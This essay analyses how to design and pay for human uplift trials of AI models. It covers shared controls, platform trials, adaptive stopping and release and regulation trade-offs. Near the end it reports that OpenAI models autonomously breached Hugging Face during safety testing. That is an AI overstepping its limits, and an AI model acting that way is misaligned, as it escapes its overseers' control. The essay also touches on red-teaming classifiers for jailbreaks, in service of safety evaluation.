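Researchers can also start with several treatments and continue with the most promising one. Suppose a safety team wants to know how much the most helpful of four models could help novices. A trial with 78 people in each of five arms, one for each model and one for control, would need 390 people. If the team instead started with 39 per arm, then added 39 more to only the best model's arm and the control arm, it would need 273. Some of the chosen model's lead would probably be due to luck, so the analysis would again need a correction.

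In medicine, an independent committee usually reviews the early results and keeps them confidential. An AI developer would have a particular reason to use such a committee, because if it learned midway that its model was helping novices, it might change the model's safeguards while participants were still using it.

### Sharing a control group

A drug company that wants to test four treatments separately needs four control groups. A single trial can compare all four treatments with one control group. With n people per arm, this reduces the total number of participants from 8n to 5n.

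The control group should ideally be larger than the others, because each person in it contributes to every comparison. With k treatments, the most efficient control arm is about √k times as large as each treatment arm. For four models it is twice as large, and the same precision then takes 4.5n people instead of 5n. With 78 people per arm and the costs assumed earlier, the designs compare as follows:

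| Design | Participants | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate trials | 624 | $7.7 million |
| One trial, five equal arms | 390 | $2.6 million |
| One trial, control arm twice as large as each other arm | 351 | $2.5 million |

About $4.3 million of the saving comes from preparing one trial instead of four. The saving would be smaller if the same team ran the four separate trials and reused its tasks and equipment. Sharing a control group also means that if its members happen to be unusually weak, all four models will look more helpful than they are.

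AI researchers already run trials with several arms. Anthropic's virology trial compared two versions of Claude and an internet-only group, and the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models. A platform trial also lets researchers add new treatments and drop old ones while it runs. When Active Site added new models in August 2025, everyone in the AI arm got them. In a platform trial, new participants would get the new models while existing participants continued with the old ones.

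This could help with a complaint that a university researcher made to Paskov and colleagues. After a study ends, reviewers may ask why it didn't include some other model, and the researcher would have to recruit a new group of people to test it. If the trial were still open, the team would need to add only one arm and some new controls.

### Why old controls mislead

New controls are necessary because people recruited months apart may not be comparable. Suppose a platform trial opens in January with model A, and 6% of the internet-only group succeed. Model B joins in July. By then, better videos and websites have raised the internet-only rate to 12%. Model B gives novices no help, so 12% of its users succeed too, and a comparison with the July controls correctly shows no effect. Compared with the January controls, however, model B appears to double the success rate. If researchers pool equal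 numbers of January and July controls, the control rate is 9%, and model B still appears to add three percentage points.

Statisticians can sometimes adjust old data for a trend over time. The usual adjustment assumes that the trend affects every arm equally, which is doubtful in AI trials. As people become more skilled with chatbots, the groups that have chatbots improve, while the internet-only group may hardly change. Better websites could instead help the internet-only group more, because it depends on them more. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that a comparison would be "very difficult" even if the same people were tested six months later.

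The saving from 8n to 5n therefore requires all four models to be in the trial together. If each model entered only after the previous one had left, each would need its own controls and the total would return to 8n. Frontier models often replace one another within months, so a platform trial would probably achieve only part of the saving.

### RECOVERY and the large simple trial

The UK's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments shows how far a well-designed trial can lower the cost per person. University of Oxford researchers led the trial and enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020. By mid-June they had enrolled more than 11,000 patients from about 175 hospitals, and on 16 June they announced that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives.

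Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received only usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the rates were 29.3% and 41.4%. Patients who didn't need oxygen seemed to do slightly worse with the drug, though that difference could have been due to chance. A small trial would probably have missed the overall benefit, because detecting a drop from 25.7% to 22.9% takes about 3,700 patients per arm by the earlier formula.

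RECOVERY could recruit so many patients because it required very little work from each hospital. Doctors enrolled people who were already on their wards, entered a few details on a website and immediately got a random treatment assignment. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. Staff completed one short follow-up form, and the researchers obtained much of their other information from National Health Service (NHS) records. Most of the early treatments were existing drugs, which doctors already knew how to use.

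A widely quoted estimate puts the cost at about $500 per patient, roughly an eightieth of the median for pivotal drug trials. The estimate probably leaves out much of the work done by staff the NHS was already paying. Even so, 7,400 patients would cost $3.7 million at that rate, compared with about $304 million at the pivotal-trial median.

RECOVERY was also a platform trial. By February 2021, its researchers had found that hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir–ritonavir, azithromycin and convalescent plasma didn't reduce deaths among hospital patients, but tocilizumab did. They compared patients assigned to each treatment with controls who had joined while it was available. By the time they tested tocilizumab, most patients were receiving steroids because of the dexamethasone result. If the researchers had used controls from the trial's first months, they might have credited tocilizumab with lives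 that steroids had saved.

Many other COVID-19 trials produced little useful evidence. In 2021 the FDA officials Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock estimated that only about 5% of the arms in these trials were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. AI developers could repeat this mistake if each runs its own safety trial with ten people per group.

RECOVERY's approach would not suit the laboratory trial well. The NHS already had the patients, the staff and a record of who died, but no institution routinely records whether novices succeed at virology. Researchers have to provide the laboratory, the materials and the assessment themselves. The approach fits better where people already use AI and a computer records the result, as in software development or customer service.

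### What regulators accept

The FDA draft on adaptive designs, E20, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards. ICH members endorsed it for public comment in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September, marked "Not for implementation". The Swiss regulator Swissmedic's report on the June 2026 ICH assembly, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, lists a different guideline as the final one adopted there, so E20 was apparently still a draft. The next assembly was due to meet on 17 and 18 November.

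The draft ICH E20 guideline favours simple adaptations over complicated ones. A planned early look with clear stopping rules may add "minimal uncertainty", but companies should generally limit the number and complexity of changes in trials meant to confirm that a drug works. They also need a "clear and compelling justification" for using an adaptive design at all. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies and EU industry groups objected that this seems to demand more effort than justifying a conventional trial. Companies that already prefer familiar methods may see the extra paperwork as another reason to avoid new ones. In comments published by the EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, one respondent also asked for the guideline to recognise platform trials explicitly.

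In January 2026 the FDA also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine new data with an estimate based on earlier evidence. The FDA expects these methods to be particularly valuable for rare diseases and children's medicines, which have few patients to recruit. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2026) gives examples such as "borrowing" data from earlier trials.

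An uplift study could borrow in the same way. Active Site had 76 people in its internet-only arm, of whom five completed the core tasks. A new trial might count them as half as many people, so that 40 new controls would provide about as much information as 78. But suppose that novices have since become better at using the internet and six of the 40 new controls succeed, or 15%. The combined estimate is

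(6 + 2.5) ÷ (40 + 38) ≈ 11%,

so the trial would overstate the uplift by about four percentage points. Giving the old data less weight would reduce both the error and the saving.

AI trials have no regulator of this kind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 voluntary guidelines and describes a field without common standards. It recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims instead of the usual 5%. This would make false positives rarer, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep the same power, which is much more than early stopping usually saves.

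### Whether better designs have made drugs cheaper

These designs have had no obvious effect on the overall cost of drugs. The standard stopping boundaries were available for more than half of the decline described by Eroom's law, and there is no good evidence that trial design ended the decline. Costs might have risen even faster without these methods.

By a rough calculation, the effect would be modest. Each approved drug costs about $516 million to develop, including failures but not the cost of capital, and phase 3 trials account for about $154 million of that. If every phase 3 trial used 20% fewer patients and its cost fell in proportion, the saving would be $31 million, or 6% of the total. RECOVERY saved far more per patient, but companies testing unfamiliar drugs usually have to collect more safety data than RECOVERY did.

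Advocates of reform say most of the benefits are still to come. Teslo lists "enabling adaptive development" among the policies that could speed progress. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, quotes a statement that Bayesian methods help address "high costs and long timelines", but the FDA's guidance is too recent to have produced measurable savings.

### Running uplift trials continuously

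In his essay for METR, Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Developers would still use benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were a good guide. AI companies could jointly fund the trials, or government institutes could run them.

Validating a benchmark might take ten trials, by the previous estimate, or about five years at two trials a year. If each trial compared four models with a shared control group, three trials would provide 12 comparisons in little more than a year. These would be less informative than 12 independent trials, since an unrepresentative control group would shift four results in the same direction, but researchers could compare several models in the same period.

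Righetti's proposal applies only where developers can correct a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can strengthen the safeguards on a version it hosts, but can't recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download. Righetti also excludes cases where the possible harm between trials would be intolerable.

He suggests in a footnote that if decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models appear. Suppose a laboratory recruits 150 people every eight weeks and assigns 50 to the internet, 50 to one model and 50 to another. Each model stays for two rounds, so 100 people use it and are compared with 100 controls recruited at the same time. Over a year, the laboratory would test about six or seven models with 975 people. If staff and other fixed costs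 were $1.43 million a year and each participant cost $3,100, the total would be about $4.5 million. That is roughly $700,000 per model, a little over a third of what Active Site's trial cost.

The continuous trial would avoid a year of preparation for each model, but each result would still take at least 16 weeks, which may be longer than the model stays at the frontier. Testing of a new model might also be delayed several weeks until the next round begins.

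A continuous trial would also benefit from frozen model versions. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers could guarantee these versions and provide them through a secure system. If a laboratory kept one frozen model in the trial for a year, it could measure how people's skills were changing. Suppose 15% of novices succeeded with that model in January and 22% in December, while the internet-only rate stayed the same. Unless the difference was due to chance, the improvement would probably come from people learning to use AI. Without the frozen model, researchers might attribute the improvement to newer models.

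Shared task libraries would make repeated trials cheaper and easier to compare. One practitioner suggests surveying experts beforehand about how well the tasks represent the real risk. If the tasks became public, however, companies might train models on them, and later participants might get answers that a model had memorised.

The continuous trial and the twice-yearly schedule are still proposals. The shared libraries and guaranteed model versions are also still proposals as services for the whole field, but individual developers can already freeze versions for their own trials.

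### Using product releases as experiments

Companies often release a product to some customers before others, which lets researchers compare the two groups. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that these comparisons are "not that expensive" because companies would stagger many releases anyway, but that researchers rarely make them.

A company could measure effects more precisely than any laboratory trial by giving 100,000 randomly chosen users a new coding model a month early and comparing them with another 100,000. If 50% of users completed a task without the new model, the comparison could detect a rise of about 0.6 percentage points.

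The order of release has to be random, or at least unrelated to how well people would do. If paying customers get the model first, they may succeed more often because they are more experienced. As in other trials, some people in the later group may use a competitor's model while they wait.

This method suits questions about everyday work much better than questions about weapons. A company can't ethically give potential attackers early access to a dangerous model to see what they do, and successful attacks would be too rare to compare anyway. Anthropic's trial of Claude Code with social scientists had some of the same advantages, since it randomised access to a product that people then used in their own work, but it was a planned experiment rather than part of a release.

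### Stopping automated tests early

The UK's AI Security Institute has already built an adaptive method for tests without human participants. Benchmarks usually repeat each question a fixed number of times because a model's answers can vary. With 200 tasks, 1,000 questions per task and five repetitions, testing one model takes a million runs. Many of these runs add little because the model's score is already clear.

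The institute's free software, optstop, checks the results as they come in. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it stops testing a question or a whole group of questions when the estimate is precise enough or when more data have stopped making it more precise. In the main experiment, precise enough meant a 97% credible interval less than five percentage points wide. If neither condition is met, the test runs to its planned end.

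This differs from a group-sequential trial, which stops when the result looks convincing. Stopping for precision is less likely to exaggerate an effect because it doesn't depend directly on how well the model does. But if a model fails its first several attempts, the estimate is low and appears precise, so testing could still stop before a rare success. The software therefore treats the interval as five times as wide when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

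*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the method in nine settings on public benchmarks, using older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the settings had 200 questions, each repeated ten times. The software ran in "shadow mode", completing every run and recording when it would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%. The scores would have changed by 0.006 on average, and by at most 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1.

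These savings depend on how many runs the evaluator planned. Ten repetitions were evidently more than most of the questions needed, and AISI notes that a test with fewer planned repetitions would save less. The main experiment also didn't test the safeguard for rare successes, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

A laboratory trial has no spare repetitions to remove. Researchers would need about 425 people in one arm to estimate a 6% success rate to within 2.5 percentage points with 97% confidence. Expert grading is easier to stop early, because ratings arrive one at a time and a developer can stop paying for them once the score is precise enough. A developer that planned 200 ratings at $50 each and stopped at 120 would save $4,000.

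## What limits testing now, and whether releases wait for human studies

### Money and computing

According to a securities filing, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1.9 million, the cost of Active Site's trial, every 15 minutes. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but paying for the whole trial would have increased the loss by only 0.3%.

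Automated tests can also be expensive when an AI agent works through long tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks. That paid for one run of each test, but an agent's results vary between runs. On one benchmark, success can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent has to succeed on all eight attempts. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000.

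| What the money buys | Cost | Time for Anthropic to take in as much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one run each | $40,000 | 19 seconds |
| The same tests, eight runs each | $320,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | $1.9 million | 15 minutes |
| A continuous laboratory trial for a year, as estimated earlier | $4.5 million | 35 minutes |
| Ten laboratory trials to validate a benchmark | $19 million | 2.5 hours |

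Paying people to do a set of tasks usually costs far more than running a model on them. Running a model once through RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, costs between $140 and $840 in computing. For the human baseline, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. At $100 an hour, their time would cost up to $56,800, enough to run models through the whole set at least 67 times. However, METR can reuse the human baseline, but it has to pay for computing again with each new model.

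Computing bills may grow as tests get longer. Hugging Face reports that researchers can shrink a benchmark of simple questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but can shrink agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the cost of testing new capabilities thoroughly at perhaps millions of dollars a year. It also reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Participants' wages don't fall, so repeating an old human study will probably become more expensive relative to repeating an old benchmark.

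Outside testers have much less money than developers. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy details of unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as Active Site's trial, even though the benchmark would involve no human participants.

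### Staff

In the essay for METR, Righetti argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money. Righetti has direct experience, but also an interest in recruiting, since the essay advertises jobs at Active Site.

Some of the work is still new to everyone. Righetti's examples are teaching novices to get the most out of a new model and searching hundreds of pages of conversation for the places where a model gave bad advice. Such a search can take a long time. RAND and SecureBio published their reanalysis of the DNA assembly failures in the Active Site trial 15 months after participants finished in August 2025.

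Righetti expects future studies to be substantially harder. To find out whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, researchers would have to recruit those teams and decide what counts as success without an established protocol to compare with. They would also need stricter oversight, because the participants' work could be dangerous.

A rich developer can move staff quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic was transferring more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards work, after moving dozens of technical staff in the preceding months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). An engineer who trains models may not know how to run a laboratory with 153 volunteers, but drug companies and universities employ many people who manage trials. Developers could probably ease the shortage within a year or two by hiring such people,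 although it would still limit how many trials could start next month.

### Access

Money and staff do little for testers who can't access the model. Some testers told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. METR's eight-hour comparison of two models might fit into a few days of access, but an eight-week laboratory trial can't.

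Developers also decide who gets access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies provide access voluntarily, testers have to "stay on their good side". Testers may therefore hesitate to ask for another month of testing or publish a result that embarrasses the developer.

Some companies have given outside evaluators more access since July. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic did so in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe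 its commitments as voluntary.

Embedded evaluators could save time by starting tests before training ends. But participants in an uplift trial need access to the model too. A company that trusts a few evaluators may be unwilling to let 77 volunteers use an unreleased model for eight weeks, especially with its safeguards off.

The price of a trial is therefore a minor obstacle for a leading developer. The number of available staff limits how many trials can run at once, and there is too little time before release for a long trial on the final model unless the developer is willing to delay the release.

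### What has to finish before release

AI developers appear to face no legal equivalent of the trials that drug companies must complete before selling a medicine. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as disclosure-based laws. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. They also mention safety reports under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet parts of the EU AI Act.

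None of these descriptions mentions a human study that developers must finish before release. They are secondary accounts and may omit conditions in the legal texts. But Amodei's campaign for new legislation also suggests that no such requirement exists. In a June 2026 essay, he argued that the US should go "beyond transparency" and give the government power to block unsafe models, which would be unnecessary if existing law already did so.

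Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, doesn't make a model's release depend on a finished human study. The policy took effect in July and was still current in early December. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. The company says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy commits Anthropic to red-teaming and bug bounties as continual checks on its safeguards.

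Other companies don't seem to wait for uplift trials either. The six other developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were evidently releasing models without them. This doesn't prove what their written policies require now, but a firm rule would probably have shown up in their testing.

Releases sometimes wait for safety work other than human studies. Constantin reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which delayed some launches. The company also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one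 another.

Human testing could still affect how long the release pause lasts, because someone has to check that the classifiers have improved, but automation may be taking over part of this work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The company compared an automated system with bounties that ran on its biological classifiers from April to September 2026.

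This is some of the evidence developers would need before replacing hours of human red-teaming with automated attacks. But Anthropic judged the comparison itself. Bounty participants also find few serious jailbreaks in well-defended models, so beating their combined findings may be easier than matching the UK institute's experts.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Anthropic has several times taken precautions without first establishing that it needed them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include misuse classifiers and stronger security for the weights. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that in internal tests, Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively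 than earlier models. Those results were a reason for concern, but they didn't show how much a novice could achieve.

At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could release Opus 4 before determining whether it was below the threshold. Otherwise, the company would have needed good evidence that it was, or would have had to delay the release.

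By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that evidence about biological risk was hard to get in time. According to Blockchain News's summary of Anthropic's account of what went wrong with earlier versions of the policy, models passed most quick biological tests. This made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong enough to show that it was high. More powerful models had appeared by the time wet-lab trials finished, as also happened during Active Site's trial.

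The policy Anthropic introduced that month no longer implies that the company will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments. Williams and Freund were concerned about the change, but they also say the old rules gave a company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause.

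The same incentive could discourage a company from running an uplift trial at all. A company that has already paid for the safeguards has less to fear from the result, and might even hope the trial shows it can relax them.

Anthropic has treated the risk of AI speeding up AI research in a similar way. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective. It had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than relying only on that judgement. In November it declared that it had met a later threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expected of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

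### When a trial is worth running

Precautions have costs of their own. Classifiers block some legitimate scientists, and screening every conversation takes computing. A trial is worth running before a decision if

p × L > C + D,

where p is the chance that the result changes the decision, L is the loss avoided if it does, C is the cost of the trial and D is the cost of any delay. A trial that can't change the decision isn't worth running at any price, at least for the purpose of making that decision.

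Suppose a new model will stay at the frontier for 26 weeks, and there is a 10% chance that it greatly helps novices make biological weapons. If it does, the expected harm over those weeks is $1 billion, which could mean a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. Strong safeguards would prevent this harm but would cost $40 million over the 26 weeks in computing and lost customers. A trial costs $1.9 million and takes 12 weeks, and each week of delay costs $35 million in lost profit and benefits to users. These numbers are invented, although $35 million is less than 3% of Anthropic's weekly revenue.

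If the developer waits for the result, p × L is 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. The delay costs 12 × $35 million, or $420 million, so waiting isn't worth it. But the developer has other choices. If harm and the cost of safeguards are spread evenly over the 26 weeks and the trial always gives the right answer, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected net benefit, compared with releasing without a trial or strong safeguards |
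|---|---|
| Wait for the trial and add safeguards if it finds danger | −$324 million |
| Release at once, run the trial and add safeguards if it finds danger | +$50 million |
| Release at once with strong safeguards and run no trial | +$60 million |
| Release at once with strong safeguards, run the trial and remove them if it finds no danger | +$77 million |

Waiting ranks last because of the delay, not the $1.9 million cost. It would be better than releasing without a trial or safeguards only if each week of delay cost less than about $8 million.

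Under the best plan, the developer uses the trial to find out whether the safeguards are unnecessary. There is a 90% chance that they are, and removing them for the last 14 weeks would then save $21.5 million. The trial is therefore worth about $19 million, ten times its cost, even though it delays nothing.

Real trials can be wrong, and the most expensive mistake in this example is to miss a real danger and remove the safeguards. If the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, running it still adds about $7 million to the value of the safeguards. If that chance is below about 66%, the trial is a bad investment. Active Site's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success from the rate it observed. A developer that removed its safeguards because of a null result from such a trial would be about $16 million worse off than if it had run no trial. It could avoid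 that loss by keeping the safeguards until it had stronger evidence.

The example also assumes that the safeguards work. If they stopped only a third of the harm, they would prevent an expected $33 million of damage but cost $40 million, so applying them before testing would no longer be worthwhile.

### Releases that can and can't be corrected

The same reasoning supports Righetti's proposal to test hosted models after release and tighten their safeguards if a trial finds significant uplift. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime.

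This works only if the safeguards exist when the result arrives. Righetti estimates that recent classifiers took teams of software engineers months to develop, so a company that started building them after an alarming result would have to withdraw the model or leave its users exposed for months longer. A company that deploys safeguards early can also learn from attacks and customer complaints, and reduce how often the model refuses harmless questions. Righetti recommends deciding in advance which trial results would trigger action.

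Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. A company can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. But someone who has already obtained a working protocol keeps it after the company tightens its safeguards, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Testing after release therefore depends on security as well as safeguards.

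Later corrections don't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Suppose the developer in the example plans to publish the weights, and people would keep using a dangerous version for years, raising the expected harm from $1 billion to $10 billion. The only effective response to an alarming trial would then be to withhold the weights.

Waiting now avoids an expected $1 billion in harm (10% of $10 billion). The delay and the trial cost $422 million, and a 10% chance of also losing the last 14 weeks of use adds an expected $49 million. The net benefit of waiting is about $529 million. Waiting breaks even if the expected harm from a dangerous model is about $4.7 billion, so the decision still depends on an estimate that nobody can make with much confidence.

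The developer could reduce the downside of waiting by hosting the model first, with safeguards, and publishing the weights only after the trial. Customers would get most of the benefits during those 12 weeks, and the developer could still decide not to publish the weights. Researchers who need to modify the weights would have to wait, as would anyone who can't send private data to the developer.

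### What a legal approval requirement would change

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs and proposed regulating it the way the US regulates aviation. Qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of risk, which The Decoder lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the others. A government agency could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks. Amodei also suggested that the FDA speed up approval of drugs discovered by AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

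Third-party testing doesn't have to involve human participants, and an agency could approve models based on benchmarks and automated attacks. If the agency required a finished uplift trial, the trial could determine the release date. In the hypothetical release at the start, waiting for a 56-day trial delayed the launch from day 26 to day 58.

Developers would then have a strong reason to make trials faster. With each week of delay costing $35 million, a company would gain by spending another $10 million on a larger laboratory if this produced the result a week sooner. It would probably also start trials on earlier versions of its models and keep trained staff between releases. But it might stick with designs the regulator had already accepted, as drug companies do.

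Human trials would cost the industry a modest amount. Five developers each running four trials a year at Active Site's price would spend a total of $38 million annually. Staffing those 20 trials would be harder. If an experienced team of four could run two trials a year, the industry would need ten such teams, along with about 3,000 participants annually. Only one large laboratory trial in biology has been run so far.

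A regulator would also need enough staff to read the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal to require evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. A deadline prevents an understaffed agency from delaying every release, but it also makes the requirement weakest when the agency is busiest.

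The best argument for an approval requirement is that developers bear most of the cost of delay, while the public bears most of the risk. In the example, strong safeguards cost $40 million and prevent an expected $100 million of harm. If the developer would pay for only 1% of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, the safeguards are worth $1 million to it. Considering only money, it would neither apply safeguards nor run a trial. It might do both out of good intentions or fear for its reputation, but a legal requirement wouldn't depend on either motive.

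A requirement would also help a developer that wants to be careful. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A law covering all developers within a country would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. It could also give testers a right to access, so they would not depend on a company's goodwill.

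The main argument against requiring human trials is that they would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. In the example, nine out of ten delays would prevent no harm. If a trial takes 12 weeks and models stay at the frontier for about as long, users would get each model only when a better one was ready for testing. Foreign developers might not have to wait. A law that specified one kind of study could also quickly become outdated, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations it will need.

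Approval before public release would also come too late for some risks. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. This objection applies less to the risks that uplift trials measure, because most outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it.

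Amodei's November essay proposes broader legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves AI. Constantin reports that companies would have to assess risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before selling it. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the US has largely stalled, although that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

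A law could require precautions without making every release wait for a trial. For example, developers might have to apply strong safeguards to any hosted model they can't show to be safe, and could relax them if a large enough trial found little uplift. A developer would pay for that trial when it expected relaxing the safeguards to save more than the trial cost, as in the last row of the table. Open-weight models above some level of capability would need a trial before release. The public would bear less of the risk while waiting for the results.
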